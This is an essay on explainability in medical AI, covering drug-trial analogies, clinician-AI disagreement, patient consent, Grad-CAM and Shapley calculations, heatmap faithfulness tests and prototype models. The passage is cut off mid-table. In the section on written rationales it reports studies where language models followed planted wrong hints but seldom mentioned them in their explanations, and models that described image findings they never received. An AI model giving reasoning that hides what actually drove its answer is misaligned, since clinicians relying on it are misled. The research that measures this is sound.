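In 2019 the philosopher Alex London compared opaque AI with drugs that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London's case against requiring explanations can be put like this:

1. Medical theories about why things work are often incomplete or wrong, so careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation.
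2. Doctors rightly use treatments that have done well in tests, even if nobody can explain them.
3. Insisting on explainable AI can mean settling for a less accurate system, which misses more disease or sends more people for unnecessary tests.
4. Doctors should therefore judge an AI system by its tested accuracy on a specific task, whether or not anyone can explain its outputs.

Medical history supports the first premise well. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and a series of trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice"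 unless there is evidence that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy. The third premise is conditional, though, so London's argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque system to an explainable one that is just as accurate.

Prescribing a drug based on trial results and acting on a flag both involve applying a group figure to an individual. This weakens the objection that a drug trial measures an average benefit, while a flag is a claim about one patient. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients improve on a drug and 40 of every 100 improve on a placebo. A doctor who prescribes the drug does not know whether this patient will be one of the extra 20. Similarly, if a flag has a positive predictive value of 16%, it is correct for 16 of every 100 flagged patients, and a doctor who acts on it does not know whether this patient is one of them.

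More importantly, the drug trial measured whether patients who took the drug did better, while validation usually measures only whether the flags matched the eventual diagnosis. A correct flag may not help the patient if the disease would never have caused harm or if the treatment fails. Evidence as good as lithium's would require comparing patients whose doctors saw the flags with patients whose doctors did not. London asks for this kind of trial before hospitals adopt a system. The drug comparison therefore supports acting on AI that has passed such trials, a much smaller group than AI with good accuracy figures.

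Chan also points out that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient led to the prescription and can check whether the patient resembles the people in the trials, but a doctor using an opaque detector may not know which features led to its finding. That makes it harder to tell when a patient is unlike those in the validation data. London points out that doctors often treat people who differ from trial populations, using judgement they cannot fully put into words. But a doctor can usually at least name the difference, such as the patient's age or a second illness.

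Drugs are also more stable than AI detectors. A lithium tablet has the same contents in every hospital, but a detector's input changes with the scanner. Without the scanner adjustment described earlier, MELD Graph's specificity would fall from 56% to 39%. In a clinic where one patient in five has a dysplasia, its positive predictive value would then fall from 29% to 23% if sensitivity stayed at 72%. Nobody could detect the change by looking at a single flag. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, a program for advising on cancer treatment whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

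These weaknesses mostly call for more testing, including at each hospital that uses the system. But testing can miss some problems that an explanation would reveal. London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have endangered patients with asthma. London correctly says that nobody had validated the model for that decision, but further tests on records from the same hospitals would have kept confirming the prediction. Developers who could see that asthma lowered the score would know to investigate. This is a good reason for developers to study how a model works, although it does not show that a doctor needs an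 explanation with every flag.

### From a reliable system to a justified action

Durán and Jongsma defend opaque AI with a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people have good reason to believe a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They say researchers can show that a process is reliable without following the steps inside it. The evidence can come from tests against known answers and real data, checks that the results do not depend on quirks of the model, the system's history of success and failure, and expert judgement. On this view, if the evidence is good, doctors can justifiably believe the outputs of a system that nobody can explain.

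They also argue that transparency would not solve the problem, because people understand the program that produces a post-hoc explanation no better than the network itself. This is a fair criticism, but it does not apply to a decision tree, which needs no second program to explain it. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent, because they say that their theory does not require transparency but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that their critics' most prominent worry concerned the merits of their theory as an alternative to transparency.

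Reliabilism is harder to apply to flags because a system can be right most of the time while most of its flags are wrong, like the imaginary system in the earlier table. It can still work if the doctor concludes only that a flagged patient has about a 16% chance of disease. That conclusion requires evidence about how often flags are correct in similar patients.

Durán and Jongsma accept that even a justified belief does not settle what to do. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups are trying to be safe, and both may believe the prediction. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the case for opaque AI compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they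 begin with this gap between belief and action.

The software's output also combines facts with value judgments. Developers choose how suspicious a scan must be before the system flags it, trading missed lesions against false alarms. A patient may weigh these errors differently. Doctors can allow for this if they know the cut-off, which is much simpler to disclose than the workings of the network.

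### Can an explanation make matters worse?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a conclusion similar to London's for different reasons. They argue that, for individual patients, current methods are unlikely to fulfil the hope that explanations will build trust, show how the AI reached its decision and reduce bias. Technical tests of heatmaps can check this claim. Their second premise is that rigorous validation is a more direct way to pursue the same goals. It includes internal validation, on patients from the same source as the training data, and external validation, on patients from elsewhere. They therefore advise against requiring explainability for AI in clinical use.

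That conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. An explanation method can be too unreliable to require but still be useful sometimes. Validation measures average accuracy, which may not apply to a patient whose scan is unusual. In the earlier example of the metal clip, the heatmap gave a reason to doubt one flag, which no accuracy figure could do. Ghassemi and colleagues criticise current methods, so better ones could weaken their first premise.

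In 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues raised a more serious doubt about whether explanations improve a user's understanding of the system. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, cite this work and warn that explanations may give a false sense of justification. For example, a heatmap might highlight part of the brain where the radiologist notices slight blurring. The radiologist assumes that the network responded to the blurring, but it may have responded to something else in the same area. The radiologist then seems to have two reasons to suspect a lesion, the flag and the blurring, but might have dismissed the blurring as normal without the flag.

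The danger depends on how the doctor uses the heatmap. A radiologist who treats it only as a suggestion of where to look, and who would have called the blurring abnormal on any scan, has verified something. But a doctor who lowers the standard for what counts as abnormal because a colourful image seems to explain it has been misled, and would have been better off with no explanation.

### When the doctor and the AI differ

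So far the doctor has mostly had no firm view of the scan. The decision is harder when the doctor has read it as normal and the AI flags it. Pozzi and colleagues call this a disagreement, meaning only that the software's output differs from the course of action the doctor prefers. They do not regard the software as an agent with opinions.

Kempt and Nagel conclude that AI cannot simply replace a doctor who gives a second opinion. When two doctors disagree, each should become less confident, and as equals they can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they see that they need more evidence. A doctor cannot do this with an AI system, and changing its settings until it gives the expected answer would defeat the purpose of the check. In their view, explanation methods do not solve the problem, because the doctor has to read reasons into what the methods show. The first doctor still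 has to justify rejecting an AI output without being able to examine the grounds for it.

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second doctor must give an opinion if the AI's diagnosis contradicts the first doctor's. If the AI and the doctor agree, nothing more is required. They compare the AI to a colleague who gives a different diagnosis and then dies before the two doctors can discuss it. They think the surviving doctor should not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis. That may be right, but an opinion can still be evidence when nobody is available to defend it, so a sensible doctor would not ignore the diagnosis and might well order another test because of it.

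This suggests that doctors could treat a flag more like an instrument reading and weigh it by its error rate. Kempt and Nagel reject the idea that AI output is merely additional evidence, because medicine treats second opinions as assessments by equals. But that shows only that a flag is not a second opinion, which they had already argued. The comparison with instruments is imperfect for other reasons. A blood test tells the doctor something new, whereas an image detector often works from the scan that the radiologist has already read, so the same unusual anatomy could mislead both. Doctors also know many of the circumstances in which a blood test goes wrong. They may know how often a neural network errs, but they seldom know when or why. Doctors can still treat a flag more like a test result than a colleague's opinion, provided they remember how little they know about its failures.

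The rule of disagreement is also weak for subtle lesions, because a second reader may miss what the first one missed. In the earlier example, an expert left 75 flags unconfirmed, 25 of them real. If a second expert independently finds half of those 25, about 12 of the remaining 62 or so flags are real, or one in five. If the second expert misses the same lesions as the first, one in three flags is still real. The second case is realistic, since five expert readers all missed the three faint lesions that MELD Graph marked. A PET scan would probably do more to settle such a disagreement than having another expert read the same MRI.

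Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to how the rule treats agreement. They argue that agreement needs justifying too, because a doctor and an AI system can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence. Cases of agreement would then also need a second doctor, and AI would make diagnosis slower. They see this as a considerable reason to reject the rule.

Suppose a doctor reads the 116 flagged scans from the earlier table and, like the AI, is right about 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the doctor will agree with about 16 of the 18 correct flags and 10 of the 98 false ones. Disease is then present in 62% of the cases where both find it, but in only 2% of those where the AI flags a scan and the doctor finds nothing. Agreement is therefore informative, but Kempt and Nagel's rule would require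 no further check when both find disease, even though nearly four in ten of these patients are healthy. Whether a further check is necessary depends less on agreement than on what the doctors plan to do next, since a 62% chance of cancer is ample reason for a biopsy but a poor reason to remove an organ.

A doctor's agreement with an AI is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right if the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis first. Kempt and Nagel, in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), warn that the doctor could then work backwards to a matching diagnosis. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has reached a diagnosis. This would not help with faint lesions that the doctor can find only after the AI has marked them.

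Pozzi and colleagues reject any single rule, whether to defer to the AI, overrule it or call a colleague. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gut bleeding. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers close monitoring. The two may differ because only the doctor has spoken to the patient, because they weigh the same evidence differently, or because they place different values on avoiding a clot and avoiding a bleed. The doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners.

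The advice to find the source of a disagreement is good. If the radiologist knows that the marked spot is a scar from an old operation, and the software had no access to that history, the flag is much weaker evidence. The compromise is less convincing, because a short course of treatment could expose the patient to bleeding without dealing with the clot properly. A lesion is either there or not, so the equivalent middle course for a doubtful flag is usually a confirmatory test or an earlier follow-up scan. Pozzi and colleagues criticise rules on human oversight for not specifying when to overrule AI, but their own approach leaves much the same decision to the doctor. Their main example of harm from overruling a computer is a rollercoaster crash, because they found little documentation of similar cases in medicine.

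### What patients need to know before an invasive step

A missing explanation affects the patient most directly in consent. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that a doctor can answer a patient's question without telling them what they wanted to know. A patient who asks why a scan used contrast dye may be told how the dye reflects sound, when they were worried about whether the doctor suspects cancer.

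Ploug and Holm identify three concerns that a patient may have after a serious diagnosis. The first is how certain the diagnosis is, which requires the doctor to explain how accurate the AI is and why they did or did not rely on it. The second is surprise, when the patient expected a different result and wants to know why the doctor ruled it out. AI explanations often do not include the system's reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The third is suspicion that something is wrong with the process, in which case the patient may want to know who developed the software, who profits from it and whether anyone has tested it on people like them.

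Explanations of AI outputs answer few of these questions. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) write in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that such an explanation might highlight important text or list measurements in a table. A heatmap shows one patient's scan and MELD Graph's report covers one patient's lesion, so Ploug and Holm go too far when they say that most explanation methods describe the system in general and not the individual case. But the patient cannot learn from either the heatmap or the report how likely the flag is to be right.

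A patient considering an invasive procedure needs to know more about the evidence for a finding than about how the network works. Suppose doctors want to implant electrodes because software marked an area of a scan where no reader can see anything wrong. They could tell the family this, and add that about two in three such marks at their hospital have been false alarms and that they do not fully know why the software chose this spot. They would then explain what the electrodes might show, what harm they could do, and what would happen if the family chose another scan or waited. If the hospital has no figures for similar patients, the doctors should say so. It is especially important to tell the family that nobody can see a lesion, because most people would assume that a doctor who proposes an operation has seen one.

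Even when a patient consents, the doctors need to judge that the disease is likely enough for the step to do more good than harm. Desperate patients may agree to almost anything, so consent protects them least in the dire situations where Chan would allow opaque AI. Ploug and Holm add that patients who distrust a result may need a way to contest it, in some cases through a right to a second opinion. For a lesion that is invisible on MRI, a second opinion will be more useful if the second doctor can order a different kind of test.

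When the doctor and the AI still disagree after a colleague has looked at the case, Chan thinks the doctor may either follow their own judgement or tell the patient about the disagreement and let them decide. Leaving the whole question to patients and their families would be unfair because they cannot tell whether a faint mark is a dysplasia, but they can decide whether a one-in-three chance of finding the source of the seizures is worth having electrodes placed in the brain.

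## Technical tests of explanation methods

Researchers can check many of Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts about explanation methods without involving doctors or patients. For example, they can hide the part of a scan that a heatmap highlights and see whether the network's output changes. Such tests show that some heatmaps carry information about the network, but heatmap quality varies between methods and tasks, and the results depend on how researchers run the test. Written explanations from language models often leave out what led to the answer. Heatmaps are most useful to developers looking for faults across many scans.

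### Where the AI looked, what it found and whether it is right

A radiologist may want to know which part of a scan the AI relied on, what it detected there and whether it is right. These questions are easy to merge because a colleague who points at a scan usually answers all three at once ("the boundary is blurred here, and I think it's a dysplasia"). A heatmap shows at most which part of the scan the AI relied on.

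Even a faithful heatmap shows at most which part of the image the network responded to. As in the earlier example of slight blurring in the brain, it does not show what the network responded to there, or whether it was a sign of disease. If a network responds to a faint texture spread across a whole organ, the heatmap may correctly colour the organ and still give the radiologist nothing to check.

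### Grad-CAM heatmaps

Grad-CAM is one of the most popular ways to make a heatmap. It uses a late layer of an image network, which contains a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map covers the whole image at low resolution. The numbers in its cells, called activations, are high wherever the network detects a certain pattern, although nobody has labelled what the pattern is. Muhammad and Bendechache set out the calculation, which has three steps:

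1. For every cell of every map, calculate how fast the disease score would rise if the activation increased slightly. This rate is the gradient.
2. Average the gradients across each map to get one weight per map.
3. For each cell, multiply each map's activation by that map's weight, add the results and replace any negative total with zero.

In symbols, y is the disease score, Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in a map:

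αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

An imaginary network has two maps of four cells each. The gradients average 0.5 in map 1 and −0.2 in map 2, so more of map 1's pattern raises the disease score and more of map 2's pattern lowers it.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted total | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
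| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The software enlarges this grid, smooths it and lays it over the scan, so the doctor sees a bright patch at the top left. The patch does not show the pattern that map 1 detects. The right-hand side looks irrelevant, although it counted against the disease. The grid is also coarse. ResNet-50, a common network, reduces a scan of 384 by 384 pixels to a final grid of 12 by 12, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide.

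The averaging in step 2 can also mislead. The four gradients in map 1 might be 0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, which still average 0.5. The top left would then be the brightest part of the heatmap, even though a small change to map 1 there would have no effect on the score. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient.

### Shapley values

Grad-CAM measures the effect of small changes, while Shapley values measure the effect of adding or removing whole features. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a prize among players who won it together. In medical AI, the players are features, such as measurements or regions of an image, and the prize is the difference between the model's output for a particular patient and a baseline output.

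Let n be the number of features and f(S) the output when the model has only the features in set S. The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The result is the average amount that feature i contributes across all possible orders of adding the features.

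Suppose an epilepsy model uses only two features, a blurred boundary and a thickened cortex. It gives a 10% probability of dysplasia with neither feature, 30% with blurring alone, 20% with thickening alone and 80% with both. Blurring adds 20 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 40. Thickening adds 10 or 50, so its value is 30. The two values add up to the full rise of 70 points.

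A doctor who reads "blurring 40, thickening 30" learns something about what the model found that a heatmap would not show. But the two numbers do not show that most of the 70-point rise came from the combination of the two features, which add only 30 points in total when each acts alone. They also do not show whether 80% is a realistic probability for this patient.

Shapley values depend on what the software puts in place of a missing feature. Using the average cortical thickness of healthy people would give different values from using the average for people with epilepsy. In an image, the software typically hides regions by blurring them or painting them grey. Twenty regions can be hidden in over a million combinations, so SHAP, the standard software, has to estimate the values. A related method, LIME, also hides parts of the image, then fits a simple model to the network's responses.

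Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, object that SHAP and LIME are approximations without formal guarantees. They prefer to look for a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the same decision, whatever values the other features take. If the epilepsy model flags everyone above 50%, that set is blurring and thickening together. The doctor would then learn about the combination, which the Shapley values hide. Finding such a set is much easier for a handful of yes-or-no features than for a scan with thousands of pixels.

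### Prototypes, concepts and written rationales

Some developers build the explanation into the model. A prototype model, for example, compares parts of a new scan with reference patterns learned in training. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the model combines these scores into a diagnosis. The doctor can see that part of the new scan resembles part of an earlier patient's scan, and how much the resemblance contributed to the diagnosis.

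A concept bottleneck model first predicts named findings, such as a nodule or a mass, and then predicts the diagnosis from those findings. This design comes closest to showing the doctor what the model detected, and a radiologist can look for the nodule on the scan.

Both designs still contain a deep network. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn that a displayed patch may depend on pixels outside it. A concept model doesn't show why its first stage predicted a finding such as a nodule. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) built a concept model for chest X-rays, using findings they chose with radiologists. It captured 88% of the findings in the radiologists' reports, but 23% of the findings it named were not in them. Those errors matter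 less than they would in a heatmap, because a radiologist can see exactly what the model got wrong.

Language models can give a written rationale that may appear to answer all of the doctor's questions. For example, it might describe a small nodule with spiky edges in the right upper lobe and conclude that cancer is likely. The model produces this text one piece at a time, based on the question, any image and the text so far. Only reasoning written before the answer can influence it, and nothing ensures that reasoning written before or after describes the calculations behind the answer.

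### Do heatmaps fall on the disease?

Localisation tests compare a heatmap with an expert's outline of the disease. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, reports that in an early test on chest X-rays by Saporta and colleagues (2022), all seven methods, including Grad-CAM, did significantly worse than radiologists. It also reports that Arun and colleagues (2021) found low reproducibility across network designs. Two networks that do the same job can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same X-ray.

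Recent tests still find large gaps between accuracy and localisation. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients and kept each patient's slices together so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. They then made Grad-CAM heatmaps and measured how often the hottest point fell inside the tumour and what share of the total heat lay there.

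They also tried an extra training method that rewards consistent heatmaps. If someone flips the scan, for instance, the heatmap should flip with it.

| Tumours and training | Correct diagnoses | Hottest point in tumour | Share of heat in tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types, standard | 93.6% | 27.2% | 11.2% |
| All types, consistency | 94.9% | 36.0% | 18.0% |
| Pituitary, standard | 94.9% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
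| Pituitary, consistency | 94.3% | 12.7% | 5.1% |

The network identified pituitary tumours very well, but its heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the tumour. Some heatmaps may have missed only narrowly, because the heatmap grid is coarse and a tumour can be small. But earlier research had shown that a network can predict the tumour type in this dataset without using the tumour. Pituitary tumours grow at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show one also shows the anatomy at that level. The heatmaps may therefore correctly show that the network relied on something else. A localisation test cannot distinguish an inaccurate heatmap from an accurate heatmap of a network that relies on something other than the tumour.

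Doctors' ratings have the same problem. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan asked a radiologist with over ten years of experience to score explanations for 60 chest X-rays, 40 of which showed cancer. Most of the heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP scored zero, meaning completely irrelevant, and many highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. Such heatmaps are a poor guide to the cancer, but they may still show accurately which areas the network used.

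### Do heatmaps show what drove the output?

Faithfulness tests change the network or its input and check whether the heatmap or the output responds as it should. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that replaces a network's learned parameters with random numbers. This erases the network's training, so a faithful heatmap should change completely. Some methods produced heatmaps that changed little. Such a heatmap may trace the edges of organs and look convincing to a doctor, but it reveals little about what the network learned.

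Newer studies mostly use deletion tests. Researchers remove parts of the image in order, starting with those the heatmap marks as hottest, and record the network's confidence after each removal. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test does the reverse, starting with an empty image and restoring the hottest parts first.

Akter and colleagues found that better localisation did not reliably make their heatmaps more faithful. With consistency training, the insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third score, based on removing larger regions, stayed at 0.57. These differences are small compared with the variation between groups of patients, which suggests that faithfulness hardly changed. A hospital that bought the version with consistency training because its heatmaps marked more tumours would not necessarily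 learn more about how the network worked.

One weakness of deletion tests is that an image with a hole in it looks unlike anything in the training data. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied how much the method of deletion matters. They trained a network to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and tested seven heatmap methods on 116 scans. They deleted patches either by painting them black or by making the network ignore them, which is called attention masking. The table gives the network's average confidence during deletion for three of the heatmap methods and for random deletion. Lower numbers suggest a more faithful heatmap.

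| How researchers chose the patches | Painted black | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method looked about as good as random removal. Whichever patches were removed, the network's confidence seems to have fallen close to one in three, the level expected from guessing among three categories. With attention masking, Grad-CAM clearly beat random removal, which is fairly good evidence that its heatmaps contain real information about the network. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM even though it corrects the averaging problem, so theoretical improvements still need testing.

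The network was right only 57% of the time, and heatmaps might behave differently in a more accurate one. A more serious limitation for doctors is that the scores are averages, so a method that does well across 116 scans can still mislead on an individual scan. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had similar scores but produced noticeably different heatmaps for scans with no lesion. This matters when the AI flags a normal-looking scan, because the radiologist has no visible lesion to check the heatmap against.

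### When methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree even when the image contains a visible target. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study of blood-smear images, compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. It measured agreement by dividing the area two regions share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. Grad-CAM scored 0.79 and 0.73 against experts' outlines of two species of parasite, much better than heatmaps did on brain tumours. But the three methods averaged only 0.58 with one another, which means that two regions of equal size would share a little under three-quarters of their area.

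In one image, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge, LIME highlighted the body of the parasite, and SHAP's highlighting was widely spread. A doctor shown only the LIME image would be reassured, but one shown only the Grad-CAM image would probably suspect an error. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan likewise found consistently low overlap between the three methods on chest X-rays.

Disagreement between methods does not prove that any of them is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical comparison of explanation methods, points out that they often calculate different quantities. Grad-CAM could give an area little colour because a slight change there has little effect, while SHAP gives it a lot because hiding it completely has a large effect. The paper recommends checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same baseline before treating a difference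 as a fault. Developers can do this, but doctors usually see one heatmap, made with settings that someone else chose, and cannot tell what another method would have shown.

### Testing written rationales

Researchers test a written rationale by removing a stated reason and asking the question again. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. The models answered 86% to 92% correctly. Each step of their reasoning had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. When the researchers blanked out these quotations one at a time, the answer changed in only about 10% of cases.

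The 10% figure probably understates how many of the stated reasons mattered. A sound diagnosis often rests on several pieces of evidence, and each can be a genuine reason without being essential. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray would not change their mind if the cough were missing.

The same objection applies to *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), which tested six language models on 150 exam questions. Removing a medical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23% of the time. In one question, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, the model cited both problems. Removing the facial features from the question left its answer unchanged, but removing the heart defect changed it.

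Bolla and colleagues also found that removing a concept changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21% against 40%), and see this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that correct answers tend to have more evidence behind them, so removing one concept is less likely to change them than to change a guess. More worryingly, they found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of their cited concepts. Some of the difference may be wording, since even a single model cited largely different concepts when asked again. Still, a doctor should not count two models as independent support for a diagnosis just because both explain it fluently.

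Afolabi and colleagues ran a more convincing test by adding a hint to the question, such as a statement that option B is correct. When the hint was wrong, the models followed it 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The hint had clearly driven many of these answers, yet ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it in their explanations, and Claude did so about half the time. In a hospital, a referral letter that already names a diagnosis might act as a hint. The explanation could then present the letter's opinion as the model's own reading of the evidence. These are 2025 models, and later ones may behave differently. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also notes that the study covered only multiple-choice questions.

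There is also some evidence that a model's written reasoning often does affect its answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) tested two medical models that answer questions about radiology images. They let each model write its reasoning, changed one clinical detail in it, such as the side of the body or the presence of a finding, and had the model continue from the edited text. The answer changed to match the edit in 62% of eligible cases for MedGemma and 74% for LLaVA-Med, while rewording the text without changing a detail altered few answers. Both models followed changes to the side of the body least often, and an error about the side would be dangerous before brain surgery.

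However, this only shows that the answer depends on the text, which may not depend on the scan. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) found that leading models readily described findings in medical images they had never received. One model ranked first on a standard set of questions about chest X-rays without seeing any of the images. Similarly, when Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan asked a chest X-ray model which features of a healthy scan indicated lung cancer, it often confidently described disease. When they asked a neutral question, it usually answered correctly that there was none.

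A rationale can therefore be faithful to how a model reached a finding of cancer, even if the nodule it cites does not exist. The useful part of a rationale for a radiologist is any claim they can check, such as the presence of a nodule of a certain size in a certain place. If they look and find nothing, the quality of the reasoning is no reason to believe the nodule exists.

### Five levels of testing for prototype models

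Prototype models are meant to link explanations to outputs more directly, but few studies have tested whether they do. Le and colleagues found 486 studies of prototypes in medical imaging up to November 2026 and examined 101 in detail. Only 26 of these offered explanations that a doctor could look at, either matching image parts or whole earlier cases. Four of the 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful, and two tested them with people.

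The survey recommends testing at five levels. Suppose a model flags a mammogram because an area resembles a stored example of a spiky-edged mass:

1. **Prototypes and output:** if the model also uses other information, does the output change when researchers switch off all the prototypes?
2. **Region and prototype:** does the similarity score fall when they hide the spiky edge?
3. **Prototype and output:** does the cancer score fall when they remove this prototype?
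4. **Clinical meaning:** do radiologists agree that the stored example shows a spiky-edged mass?
5. **Usefulness:** do radiologists make better decisions with the explanation than with the output alone?

A model can pass some levels and fail others. For example, the spiky edge may match the prototype perfectly while the diagnosis depends mostly on something else. Of the four faithfulness studies, one tested the link between region and prototype, and three tested whether the explanation drove the output. None tested both, so none checked the full path from image to diagnosis.

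The two studies that involved people were not among these four, so none of the 26 tested both faithfulness and usefulness. One recruited only a medical student and a non-expert. The other, by Nicolson and colleagues, was the only study to compare clinicians' decisions with and without the explanations. It found that adding explanations to the model's predictions did not significantly improve accuracy. Le and colleagues selected the 101 studies mainly for new technical ideas, so the proportions may differ in the other 385, although researchers who design new explanation methods are the people one would most expect to test them.

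### Finding artefacts during development

Explanations have been better at revealing that a network relies on an artefact, a feature of the image unrelated to the disease. For example, hospitals often place text markers on X-rays. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a network can learn that the hospital's marker predicts disease. The network will do well on new scans from the same hospitals but fail elsewhere. Le and colleagues describe prototypes that responded to text markers, image edges and coloured patches on skin.

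A developer who looks through many heatmaps may notice that the colour often falls on the marker and suspect that the network relies on it. To test this, they can cover the marker and run the network again, or add it to scans of healthy people and see whether the disease score rises. Prototype models can be simple to repair. PIP-Net, one of the models in the survey, lets developers switch off a bad prototype by setting its weight to zero.

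This works even if the heatmaps are not very reliable. Suppose a method highlights the marker in 30% of scans when the network relies on it, and in 10% when it does not. An auditor who checks 200 scans would expect about 60 highlighted markers in the first case and 20 in the second, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. A doctor has only one scan. If the doctor thought there was a 10% chance that the network relied on the marker, seeing it highlighted would raise that to just 25%.

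The auditor also has more ways to follow up than a doctor does. Auditors usually know the patients' diagnoses and can edit the scans, rerun the network and compare hospitals. With the malaria image, they could digitally remove the stain and see whether the network still detected a parasite. A doctor would be unsure whether to believe Grad-CAM or LIME, and would do better to examine the blood again.

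Heatmaps will not reveal every shortcut. A network that relies on the overall brightness of a scanner's images may produce no suspicious spot, because brightness affects the whole image. An artefact can also lie in the same place as the disease. If most patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain in their X-rays, a heatmap that highlights the affected side could mean that the network is detecting either the disease or the drain. To find out which, developers would have to test the network on patients who have not yet been treated.

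Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, accept that explanation tools are useful for finding faults. For users such as doctors, they want experts to verify AI outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of using after-the-fact explanations. They argue partly that a separate explanation of an opaque model is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is too sweeping, because deletion tests can measure faithfulness approximately, and an incomplete explanation can still expose a text marker. But their distinction between finding faults and supporting users fits the evidence from these tests. Developers can use a heatmap to decide which experiment to run next, while a doctor with one flagged patient will usually learn more from a confirmatory test.

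## Reader experiments with marks and heatmaps on images

Researchers use reader studies to test whether an explanation improves doctors' decisions, which technical tests cannot settle. Clinicians in these studies read scans whose diagnoses are already established, with and without some form of AI help. Marks and heatmaps have raised accuracy in several of these studies, mostly because readers accepted more of the AI's correct advice. There is less evidence that they help readers reject wrong advice, and the clearest result showing this may be due to how the researchers created the errors.

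### Telling right advice from wrong

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites a definition under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. An explanation that makes doctors follow both correct and incorrect advice more often does not improve this ability, but it can still raise their accuracy because most advice from a reasonably good system is right.

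In the invented example below, an AI system is right on 80 of 100 scans. Doctors see either its advice alone or its advice with one of two explanations.

| What doctors see | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions per 100 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 70% | 40% | 68 |
| With explanation A | 80% | 50% | 74 |
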